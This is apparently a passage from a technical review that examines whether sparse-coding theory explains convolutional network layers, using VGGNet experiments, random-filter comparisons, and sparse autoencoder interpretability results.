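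A second test used codes fitted to real activations. Gilbert and colleagues took the output of conv(5,1), found a code for it by ℓ1-penalised least squares, kept the largest coefficient in each pool and refitted the values on that support. The ratios were again close to 1, and their centre and range both deviated by less than about 0.05. This is better evidence than the first test because the signs were no longer random. But a code with one coefficient per pool can use at most a quarter of the atoms, and because there are no more atoms than input numbers, such codes cannot reproduce most inputs exactly. They give no figure for how well the recovered codes fitted the activations.

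Neither test can establish the model-RIP, because it must hold for every allowed code. The feature maps in the last block of VGGNet have 14 × 14 positions, so conv(5,2) has about 25,000 pools of 2 × 2. Even counting only codes that fill every pool, there are more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible supports, so 1,000 random samples are very unlikely to include the worst one.

The coherence is 0.41, the inner product of two atoms that can partly cancel when their coefficients are equal in size. That code has a ratio of 0.77, so δ₂ₖ is at least 0.41. If the atoms lie in different pools, δₖ is also at least 0.41. Theorem 3.3 is uninformative when δ₂ₖ exceeds about 0.17, as it does here.

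Even the favourable measurements would give a loose bound. The model-RIP limits squared lengths, so a deviation of 0.05 in the ratio corresponds to a constant of about 0.1. If both constants had that value, the bound on the relative error would be 0.61.

Checking every code is not practical either. Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012) prove in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* that testing a matrix for the ordinary restricted isometry property (RIP) is NP-hard. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) extends the result to approximate tests. The ordinary RIP is the model-RIP with one coefficient in every pool, so no general test for the model-RIP can be easier. A faster test might still exist for convolutional dictionaries.

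The measurements suggest that VGGNet's filters satisfy something like the weaker, statistical version of the property defined in *Orthogonal symmetric Toeplitz matrices for compressed sensing* (2010), which only has to hold with high probability for a randomly chosen sparse code. However, Theorem 3.3 requires the worst-case version, because the error between the true code and its estimate depends on the filters and is not a random code.

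### Rebuilding the activations

If the trained filters act as a dictionary, their transpose should rebuild a layer's input. Gilbert and colleagues tested this on the outputs of VGGNet's first four pooling layers. They applied one step of iterative hard thresholding (IHT) with the filters of the next layer, multiplied the code by the dictionary, and scaled the result to the same length as the original activations. When two vectors have equal lengths, a relative error e corresponds to a cosine of 1 − e²/2 between them:

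| Layer | Error, trained filters | Cosine | Error, random filters | Cosine | Image error, trained filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool(1) | 0.895 | 0.60 | 0.872 | 0.62 | 0.423 |
| pool(2) | 0.961 | 0.54 | 0.926 | 0.57 | 0.692 |
| pool(3) | 0.912 | 0.58 | 0.862 | 0.63 | 0.326 |
| pool(4) | 1.051 | 0.45 | 0.992 | 0.51 | 0.379 |

For comparison, random activations of the same length have an error of 1.414 and a cosine of zero. The rebuilt activations are clearly better than that, but they are not close to the originals. With a cosine of 0.45 to 0.60, they account for only 20% to 36% of the originals' energy even at the best possible scale, which would leave an error of 0.80 to 0.89.

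Random activations are also a weak baseline. Pooled activations are never negative, so even a map with the same positive value everywhere has a positive cosine with them. If the non-zero activations followed an exponential distribution, the cosine between such a map and the originals would be √(p/2), where p is the share of non-zeros. For the four pooling layers, this gives 0.64, 0.59, 0.48 and 0.34. Under this assumption, the constant map would score higher than the trained filters in the first two layers and lower in the next two.

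Random filters rebuilt the activations better than the trained filters in all four layers. Gilbert and colleagues attribute this to the lower coherence of random filters, which agrees with the theory's assumptions. But the result also weakens the case that the trained filters are the dictionary that builds these activations, since random filters have no special relation to the activations. A good dictionary with high coherence could still do badly in a single pursuit step, so separating the two explanations would require a test with a better pursuit method. Gilbert and colleagues also say they put each pooled value at the first position of its pool, which may have added to the errors.

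The image errors in the last column are much smaller, but the trained decoder and the true switches supply much of each image. They produced rough object shapes even with random activations. The two kinds of error also follow different orders. The activations from pool(4) have the largest error, but the images decoded from them have the second smallest.

### Random filters as a substitute

The theorem that random filters have the model-RIP says nothing directly about trained filters. Gilbert and colleagues therefore tested whether random filters are a realistic substitute. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with either random, fixed filters or trained ones, and chose the best filter size and number of filters for each:

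| Filters | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.5% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| Trained | 68.1% | 83.3% | 89.3% |

With one layer, random filters are nearly as good as trained ones. Adding a third layer gains 6 points for trained filters and almost nothing for random ones, which widens the gap to 14.5 points. The best random networks also had twice as many filters in the first layer. Gilbert and colleagues describe the random networks as not far off the trained ones, which is fair for one layer but not for three.

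Later experiments seem more favourable to random filters. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022) reports that freezing the first layer of a VGG network at its random starting values makes almost no difference to CIFAR-10 accuracy if the network is deep enough. Gavrikov and Keuper froze all the spatial filters of several networks and trained everything else. On ImageNet, most lost only 3.2 to 8.2 points of accuracy, but ResNet-18 lost 35.3.

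The networks that performed well with random spatial filters have a trained 1 × 1 convolution after each spatial one, which ResNet-18 lacks. The 1 × 1 convolution forms weighted sums of the random filters' outputs. Without a non-linearity in between, this is equivalent to applying weighted sums of the filters themselves, so training can still produce almost any filter. The individual spatial filters can therefore be random, but the combined filters that a dictionary would contain are still learned.

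*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* describes networks whose weights are random but share the correlations of a trained network's weights. With fixed wavelets as spatial filters, such a network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 89% after its final classifier was retrained, compared with 92% for the fully trained network. The approximation was inadequate on ImageNet at practical network sizes. A recovery theorem for correlated random filters would be closer to real networks than one for independent weights, but it would have to handle the coherence that the correlations cause.

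### Layers that the theory does not describe

Gilbert and colleagues analyse a single pool per filter, whereas VGGNet uses 2 × 2 pools, and only after five of its 13 convolutions. Conv(5,2) has no pooling after it, so the pools in the model-RIP tests were hypothetical. One pool per filter would allow at most 512 non-zero activations in that layer, but a typical image produces about 20,700.

Some research networks still resemble VGGNet. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) uses six layers of 3 × 3 convolution, batch normalisation and ReLU, with 2 × 2 max pooling after every second layer. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) notes that ReLU and its variants remain dominant in convolutional networks.

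ConvNeXt V2 departs further from the theory. It reduces resolution with strided convolutions instead of max pooling, so no pooling step selects a support between stages. Each block applies the single-channel filters, normalises the result, mixes the channels with a 1 × 1 convolution and then applies GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. The normalisation uses the mean and spread of the current input at each position, so the effective threshold rises and falls with the strength of the input, whereas the theory uses a fixed threshold.

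GELU multiplies each response by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than it, so negative responses shrink towards zero but rarely become exactly zero. In a ResNet trained with GELU, Shvetsov and colleagues counted only 8% of the activations as zero. After one epoch of further training with ReLU, 58% were zero and accuracy had fallen from 94.0% to 93.1%. Evidently, many of the GELU activations were small enough to remove with little loss of accuracy, so the network was approximately sparse.

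The kind of proximal step that produces ReLU cannot reproduce GELU exactly, whatever the penalty. That step minimises ½(z − v)² plus a penalty on z, so its solution never decreases as the response v increases. GELU does decrease, from nearly 0 for very negative responses to about −0.17 near v = −0.75, before it rises again.

Residual connections don't fit the multi-layer model, in which the code of one layer is the signal that the next dictionary builds. A ConvNeXt block adds its output to its input, so the next block receives the sum of everything the earlier blocks of that stage have produced. This sum can be negative and need not be sparse, even if each block's internal activations are sparse.

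## What the correspondence explains about learned features, and what it leaves out

Discussions of sparsity in neural networks often conflate two claims. The pursuit claim is that a layer computes a sparse code of its input, using its own filters as the dictionary. The feature claim is that a trained network's activations are sparse combinations of other patterns, which researchers have to learn from the activations.

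The feature claim and the pursuit claim need separate evidence. Suppose a layer has two units with activations (0.6, 0.8). Both units are active, so the activations are not sparse, but a single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) accounts for them completely. The feature claim can therefore be true of a layer whose dense activations are evidence against the pursuit claim. Conversely, if a layer recovers the sparse code of its input exactly, each unit already represents one pattern, and a second dictionary may add nothing.

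The multi-layer model of Papyan and colleagues connects the two claims by assuming that one layer's activations are sparse combinations of the next layer's filters. Most research on features does not assume this and instead fits a new dictionary.

### What a layer's own filters explain

The pursuit claim helps explain why rectified filter responses can preserve most of the input, but part of the explanation is unrelated to sparsity. In the length-6 dictionary, DDᵀ is twice the identity, so every signal can be recovered exactly from its twelve linear responses as x = ½DDᵀx. Sparse coding explains why much of the input can survive even when the layer discards most of those responses. For x = 3a₁ + 2b₄ and a threshold of 1.6, only two responses remain, yet the signal reconstructed from them, 1.4a₁ + 0.4b₄, has a cosine of 0.95 with x. But at the same threshold, the layer loses the constant signal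 completely.

The claim also explains how the bias controls sparsity and why overlapping filters cause false responses.

The correspondence does not predict which filters a network will learn. In VGGNet, random filters reconstructed the activations slightly better than trained ones did, so training did not make the filters better at one-step reconstruction.

### Training as supervised dictionary learning

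Training a classifier minimises errors in the labels, not errors in rebuilding the image. Papyan and colleagues answer this objection with supervised dictionary learning, which Mairal and colleagues had proposed in 2012 for a single dictionary. The multi-layer version is to

minimise Σⱼ ℓ(hⱼ, U, z*(xⱼ)) over the dictionaries D₁, …, D_L and the classifier U,

where hⱼ is the label of training signal xⱼ, ℓ is the loss, and z*(xⱼ) is the deepest code in the exact solution of the deep coding problem. If the forward pass replaces the exact solution, this becomes the ordinary training problem of a convolutional network. Papyan and colleagues conclude that the two problems are equal under that approximation.

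The equality is correct, but it mostly restates the training problem. An exact solution requires every training signal to equal D₁z₁, which excludes any dictionary that cannot build the signals. The forward pass returns an output for any filters, so substituting it for the exact solution removes the only constraint that tied the filters to the structure of the input.

If the task is to distinguish 3a₁ + 2b₄ from 3a₁ in the small dictionary, ordinary training would accept a filter bank containing only b, but exact supervised dictionary learning would reject it. With a threshold of 1.6, a layer with this filter separates the two signals perfectly, because it outputs 0.4 at position 4 for the first and zero everywhere for the second. But the samples of every shift of b sum to zero, while those of each signal sum to about 4.24, so no code over b can reconstruct either signal.

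There is some evidence that training finds dictionary-like filters anyway. *Convolutional Neural Networks in View of Sparse Coding*, a set of lecture slides from 2017, compares AlexNet's first-layer filters with Olshausen and Field's dictionary for natural images. Both contain small, oriented edge patterns. The resemblance suggests that both procedures capture the same regularities in photographs, though not necessarily for the same reason. Guth and Ménard found that training with random labels still produces much the same spatial patterns, so a good account of training should explain what the images contribute independently of the labels. Sparse coding could provide such an account, but the equivalence of the two training problems does not test whether it does.

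Papyan and colleagues take the filters as fixed after training and bound the error in the codes of a single signal. Their theorems include neither the number of training images nor the error rate on new images, so they don't address generalisation. They would also apply to a network that had memorised random labels, provided that its filters and codes met the conditions.

### Sparse autoencoders

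Researchers usually investigate the feature claim with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on the activations of another network, whose weights stay fixed. For an activation vector h, it computes

z = ReLU(W(h − c) + b), ĥ = Dz + c,

where c is an offset. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on ‖z‖₁. The columns of D are the learned features, and z says how strongly each is present.

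This method assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, state it as h ≈ Dz, where D has many more atoms than dimensions and small mutual coherence, and z has few non-zero coefficients. These are the usual conditions of sparse coding, applied to activations instead of images.

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same form as a convolutional layer's thresholding step, and is identical to it if the encoder weights W are the transpose of the decoder's dictionary D. Most SAEs learn W separately, as LISTA does. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the k largest responses, which makes it a first step of iterative hard thresholding. Unlike an image classifier, an SAE learns to reconstruct its input, so D is a dictionary by design. It remains doubtful whether one encoding step can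 find the sparse code.

### The cost of encoding in one step

Three unit vectors in the plane, 120° apart, show the difficulty. Each pair has an inner product of −½, and the three add up to zero. Every point in the plane has exactly one non-negative code with at most two non-zeros, so the problem is solvable. With W = Dᵀ and no bias, the encoder correctly codes any feature that appears alone. For d₁, the responses are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. But for d₁ + d₂ the responses are ½, ½ and −1, so the encoder halves both coefficients. Doubling W corrects this sum but makes the coefficient of a feature that appears alone twice as large as it should be.

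*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that no choice of W avoids this. Suppose N features share M dimensions, with M < N, and any two features can occur together. Entry Gᵢⱼ of the matrix G = WD is the response of unit i to feature j. When feature i occurs alone with coefficient 1, unit i must output 1, so Gᵢᵢ = 1. Adding feature j must leave that output unchanged, so Gᵢⱼ = 0. G must therefore be the identity matrix, which has rank N, but WD has rank at most M because it passes through only M dimensions.

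The theorem uses a strict standard, under which an encoder must recover the exact values of every allowed code. This is consistent with the thresholding guarantees, which ensure the correct support for weakly overlapping atoms but allow errors in the values. O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier positive results for autoencoders assume randomly drawn codes or an encoder that starts close to the correct dictionary. The theorem's argument does not apply to encoders with several steps.

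The gap was moderate in synthetic tests with 16 features in eight dimensions and three features active at a time. O'Neill and colleagues measured the average correlation between true and estimated coefficients. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, one with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the one-step encoder. When each method also had to learn the dictionary, iterative sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the rest. Removing the bias did not significantly change the SAE's accuracy or the number of active features, so an encoder with its own W can evidently suppress weak features without an explicit threshold.

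They also compared three encoders on 768-dimensional activations from the language model GPT-2 Small, using dictionaries of 16,896 features. A second language model wrote a description of each feature, and the interpretability score measured how well that description predicted where the feature was active.

| Encoder | Normalised error | Active features | Features never active | Median interpretability |
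|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| One hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Locally competitive algorithm, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The count for the last row leaves out coefficients below 0.00001. The hidden layer helped. The true sparse coding algorithm had the fewest active features but the largest error, and it was no more interpretable than the one-step encoder. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they had not tuned it well. Until someone repeats the comparison with better tuning, the results support more powerful encoders in general but not sparse coding in particular.

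### Better codes or better dictionaries

If one-step encoding were the main problem, a better pursuit with the same dictionary should solve it. A better pursuit does improve reconstruction. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that orthogonal matching pursuit reduced the error by 15% to 25% compared with the trained encoder in every setting tested. A form of iterative hard thresholding achieved only part of that reduction, possibly because the activations are not exactly sparse in the learned dictionary.

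Lower reconstruction error has not reliably meant better features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews experiments in which extra ISTA steps on a fixed dictionary improved reconstruction but hardly changed how well the features predicted known concepts. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the inference method from that of the dictionary. On synthetic data, FISTA with the true dictionary recovered the codes almost perfectly, even for combinations of features absent from the training data. FISTA with the SAE's dictionary fell short of this because many of the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions.

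They conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. The encoder may still be part of the problem, because an SAE trains both parts together and a weak encoder can distort the dictionary. In small tests by O'Neill and colleagues, for example, more powerful encoders led to dictionaries about 10% closer to the true one. At larger scales, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that classical dictionary learning also failed.

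Their introduction also estimates that, for a million features with 100 active at once, non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions, while a purely linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096 dimensions. But both estimates come from formulas with unknown constant factors, which the calculation sets to 1, so they illustrate how the requirements grow, not the exact limits. An SAE falls between the two cases because it applies a threshold after its linear step.

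Another approach is to use the better pursuit during training. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the encoder with matching pursuit, which repeatedly selects the atom that best matches the residual and subtracts that atom's contribution. For 3a₁ + b₄, the signal whose small coefficient can't be found with any single threshold, the first step removes 3a₁ and the second finds b₄ exactly. But the method does not refit earlier coefficients, so for 3a₁ + 2a₂, two steps give coefficients of 4 and 1.5 instead of 3 and 2.

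Costa and colleagues tested the method on 20 synthetic features, of which nine were special cases of three more general ones. Standard SAEs tended to merge the special features with the general ones, while matching pursuit kept them apart unless the special features overlapped strongly. On activations from four vision models, matching pursuit also reconstructed more of the variance with the same number of active features. Its dictionary atoms overlapped more overall than those of ordinary SAEs, but the atoms it selected together overlapped less. The thresholding theorems rely on coherence over the whole dictionary, which may therefore be the wrong measure for an encoder that works on residuals.

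A larger test was less favourable. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Matching pursuit reconstructed these activations well without learning the true features, because it used the overlap between features to fit details that no single feature explained. Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct the activations from several nested subsets of their features, recovered the true features best but reconstructed the activations comparatively poorly. A feature's overlap with its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15, so the coherence is at least that high. The worst-case guarantees therefore allow at most three active features, far fewer than the 34 or so in even this idealised version of the feature claim.

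### Features that extend over an image

A standard SAE applied to feature maps codes each position separately. In convolutional sparse coding terms, each filter covers one position, so a stripe contains only the coefficients at that position. Atoms at neighbouring positions cannot interfere, but a pattern that extends over several positions needs a separate coefficient at each one.

Mencattini and colleagues argue that this splits visual concepts into fragments. Their version divides the code into a smooth part, which neighbouring positions tend to share, and a local part for boundaries and small objects. It recovered known features better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. They also tested it on DINOv2, which is a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network, comparing each SAE feature with a supervised detector for the same object class. With TopK, the features' relative score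 rose from 57.5 to 65.4. Reconstruction worsened, mainly in fine spatial detail, where the share of variance explained was 0.37 lower than for the standard SAE.

Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, use a convolutional decoder. The encoder produces a map of responses for each feature, keeps the k maps with the most energy, and then keeps only the strongest positions within each. Up to discretisation, the decoder is a dictionary of shifted filters, so the stripe condition guarantees a unique code for it as well. If each map keeps only one position, the allowed codes are the same as in Gilbert and colleagues' model with one pool per filter. The encoder's selection still differs from that model's projection, because finding the nearest allowed code would mean ranking the maps by their largest response instead of their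 total energy.

When a digit moved across the image, this encoder kept using the same features and only shifted their positions, while a standard SAE switched to different ones. It also needed about a tenth as many features for the same reconstruction quality, though each feature required more computation. Tolooshams and colleagues trained it on images, not on the activations of a classifier. The experiments therefore show that convolutional structure helps describe images, but they do not test either claim about trained networks.

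### Sparse autoencoders on convolutional networks

Most work on SAEs concerns language models and vision transformers, and there is less evidence from convolutional networks. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Klindt and colleagues in which K-means clustering scored better than SAEs on measures of interpretability. K-means represents each activation vector by its nearest cluster centre, which is equivalent to a code with exactly one non-zero entry. Combining several features therefore brought no measurable gain in interpretability for those activations, which is a problem for the feature claim unless a better SAE would change the result.

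Later studies mostly present examples. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes features of an older classifier with parallel branches, including some that appear to extend across several layers. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on the last stage of a ConvNeXt that identifies aircraft. Several features matched recognisable parts of an aircraft, and Sharma tested some of them by suppressing each one and measuring the change in class scores. Other features responded to several unrelated patterns. Their locations were also coarse, as expected, because each position in that stage corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels.

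*SALVE* (2025) applies an SAE to ResNet-18 after average pooling has reduced each feature map to one number. These 512-dimensional vectors contain no spatial positions, so the SAE's dictionary has no convolutional structure. Recognisable features in any of these networks support the feature claim to some degree, but they give no evidence about whether the network's own layers perform a pursuit.

### Accounts that start elsewhere

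Some theories explain the same layers without a dictionary. Papyan and colleagues describe a 2015 result by Giryes and colleagues, who proved that fully connected networks with independent random weights preserve the distances between inputs well enough for stable recovery of the data. A calculation for a single layer shows the effect. Take two inputs of length one at an angle θ, many random Gaussian filters, no bias, and outputs rescaled to an average squared length of one. After ReLU, the squared distance is close to

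2 − (2/π)(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

For small angles this equals the original squared distance. At a right angle the squared distance falls from 2 to 1.36, and for opposite inputs it falls from 4 to 2, so no distance shrinks by more than a factor of √2.

Distance preservation explains why features can retain information about the input even when neither the input nor the features are sparse. Model-RIP is a related condition, but it concerns whether a dictionary approximately preserves the lengths of codes when it turns them into signals. Distance preservation does not explain what individual units mean, because rotating all the activations would leave every distance the same. It also describes random networks better than trained ones, which have to bring different images of the same class closer together.

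Probabilistic rendering models treat the position of a pattern as a hidden variable. *Convolutional Neural Networks in View of Sparse Coding* compares one of them, by Patel and colleagues, with the multi-layer sparse model and notes that it makes the feature maps sparse with a random mask. A simplified model with one pool shows how pooling can infer a position. Suppose that the input is either noise of variance σ², or the same noise plus an atom with coefficient t at an unknown position g. Let p be the prior probability of each position and q that of no pattern. Given x, the logarithm of how much more probable a pattern at g is than no pattern is

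s(g) = (t d_gᵀx − t²/2)/σ² − ln(q/p).

The score of the best explanation is the larger of zero and the largest s(g). Convolution, bias, ReLU and max pooling compute exactly this, and the switch gives the most probable position. The output now measures evidence for a pattern, whereas in sparse coding it estimates the pattern's strength. The bias also reflects how rare the pattern is, since rarer patterns need a stronger response. But the calculation assumes that nothing else is in the input, so overlapping patterns would cause the same interference as in a thresholding pursuit.

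*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) starts from compression. It interprets the layers of convolutional, residual and transformer networks as successive steps of an algorithm that shortens the description of the data or increases the information gained from it. Dictionary learning is among the simplest cases it covers. Each layer improves the representation it receives, whereas in ML-CSC each layer adds a new dictionary to the description of the signal. The compression account therefore suits residual networks better.

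An objective of this kind also specifies what a good representation is, so it could in principle be used to predict which filters a network should learn. Papyan and colleagues' theorems cannot be used this way. The prediction would still need to be tested on ordinary classifiers, because interpreting their layers as compression steps does not show that training on labels produces the filters those steps require.
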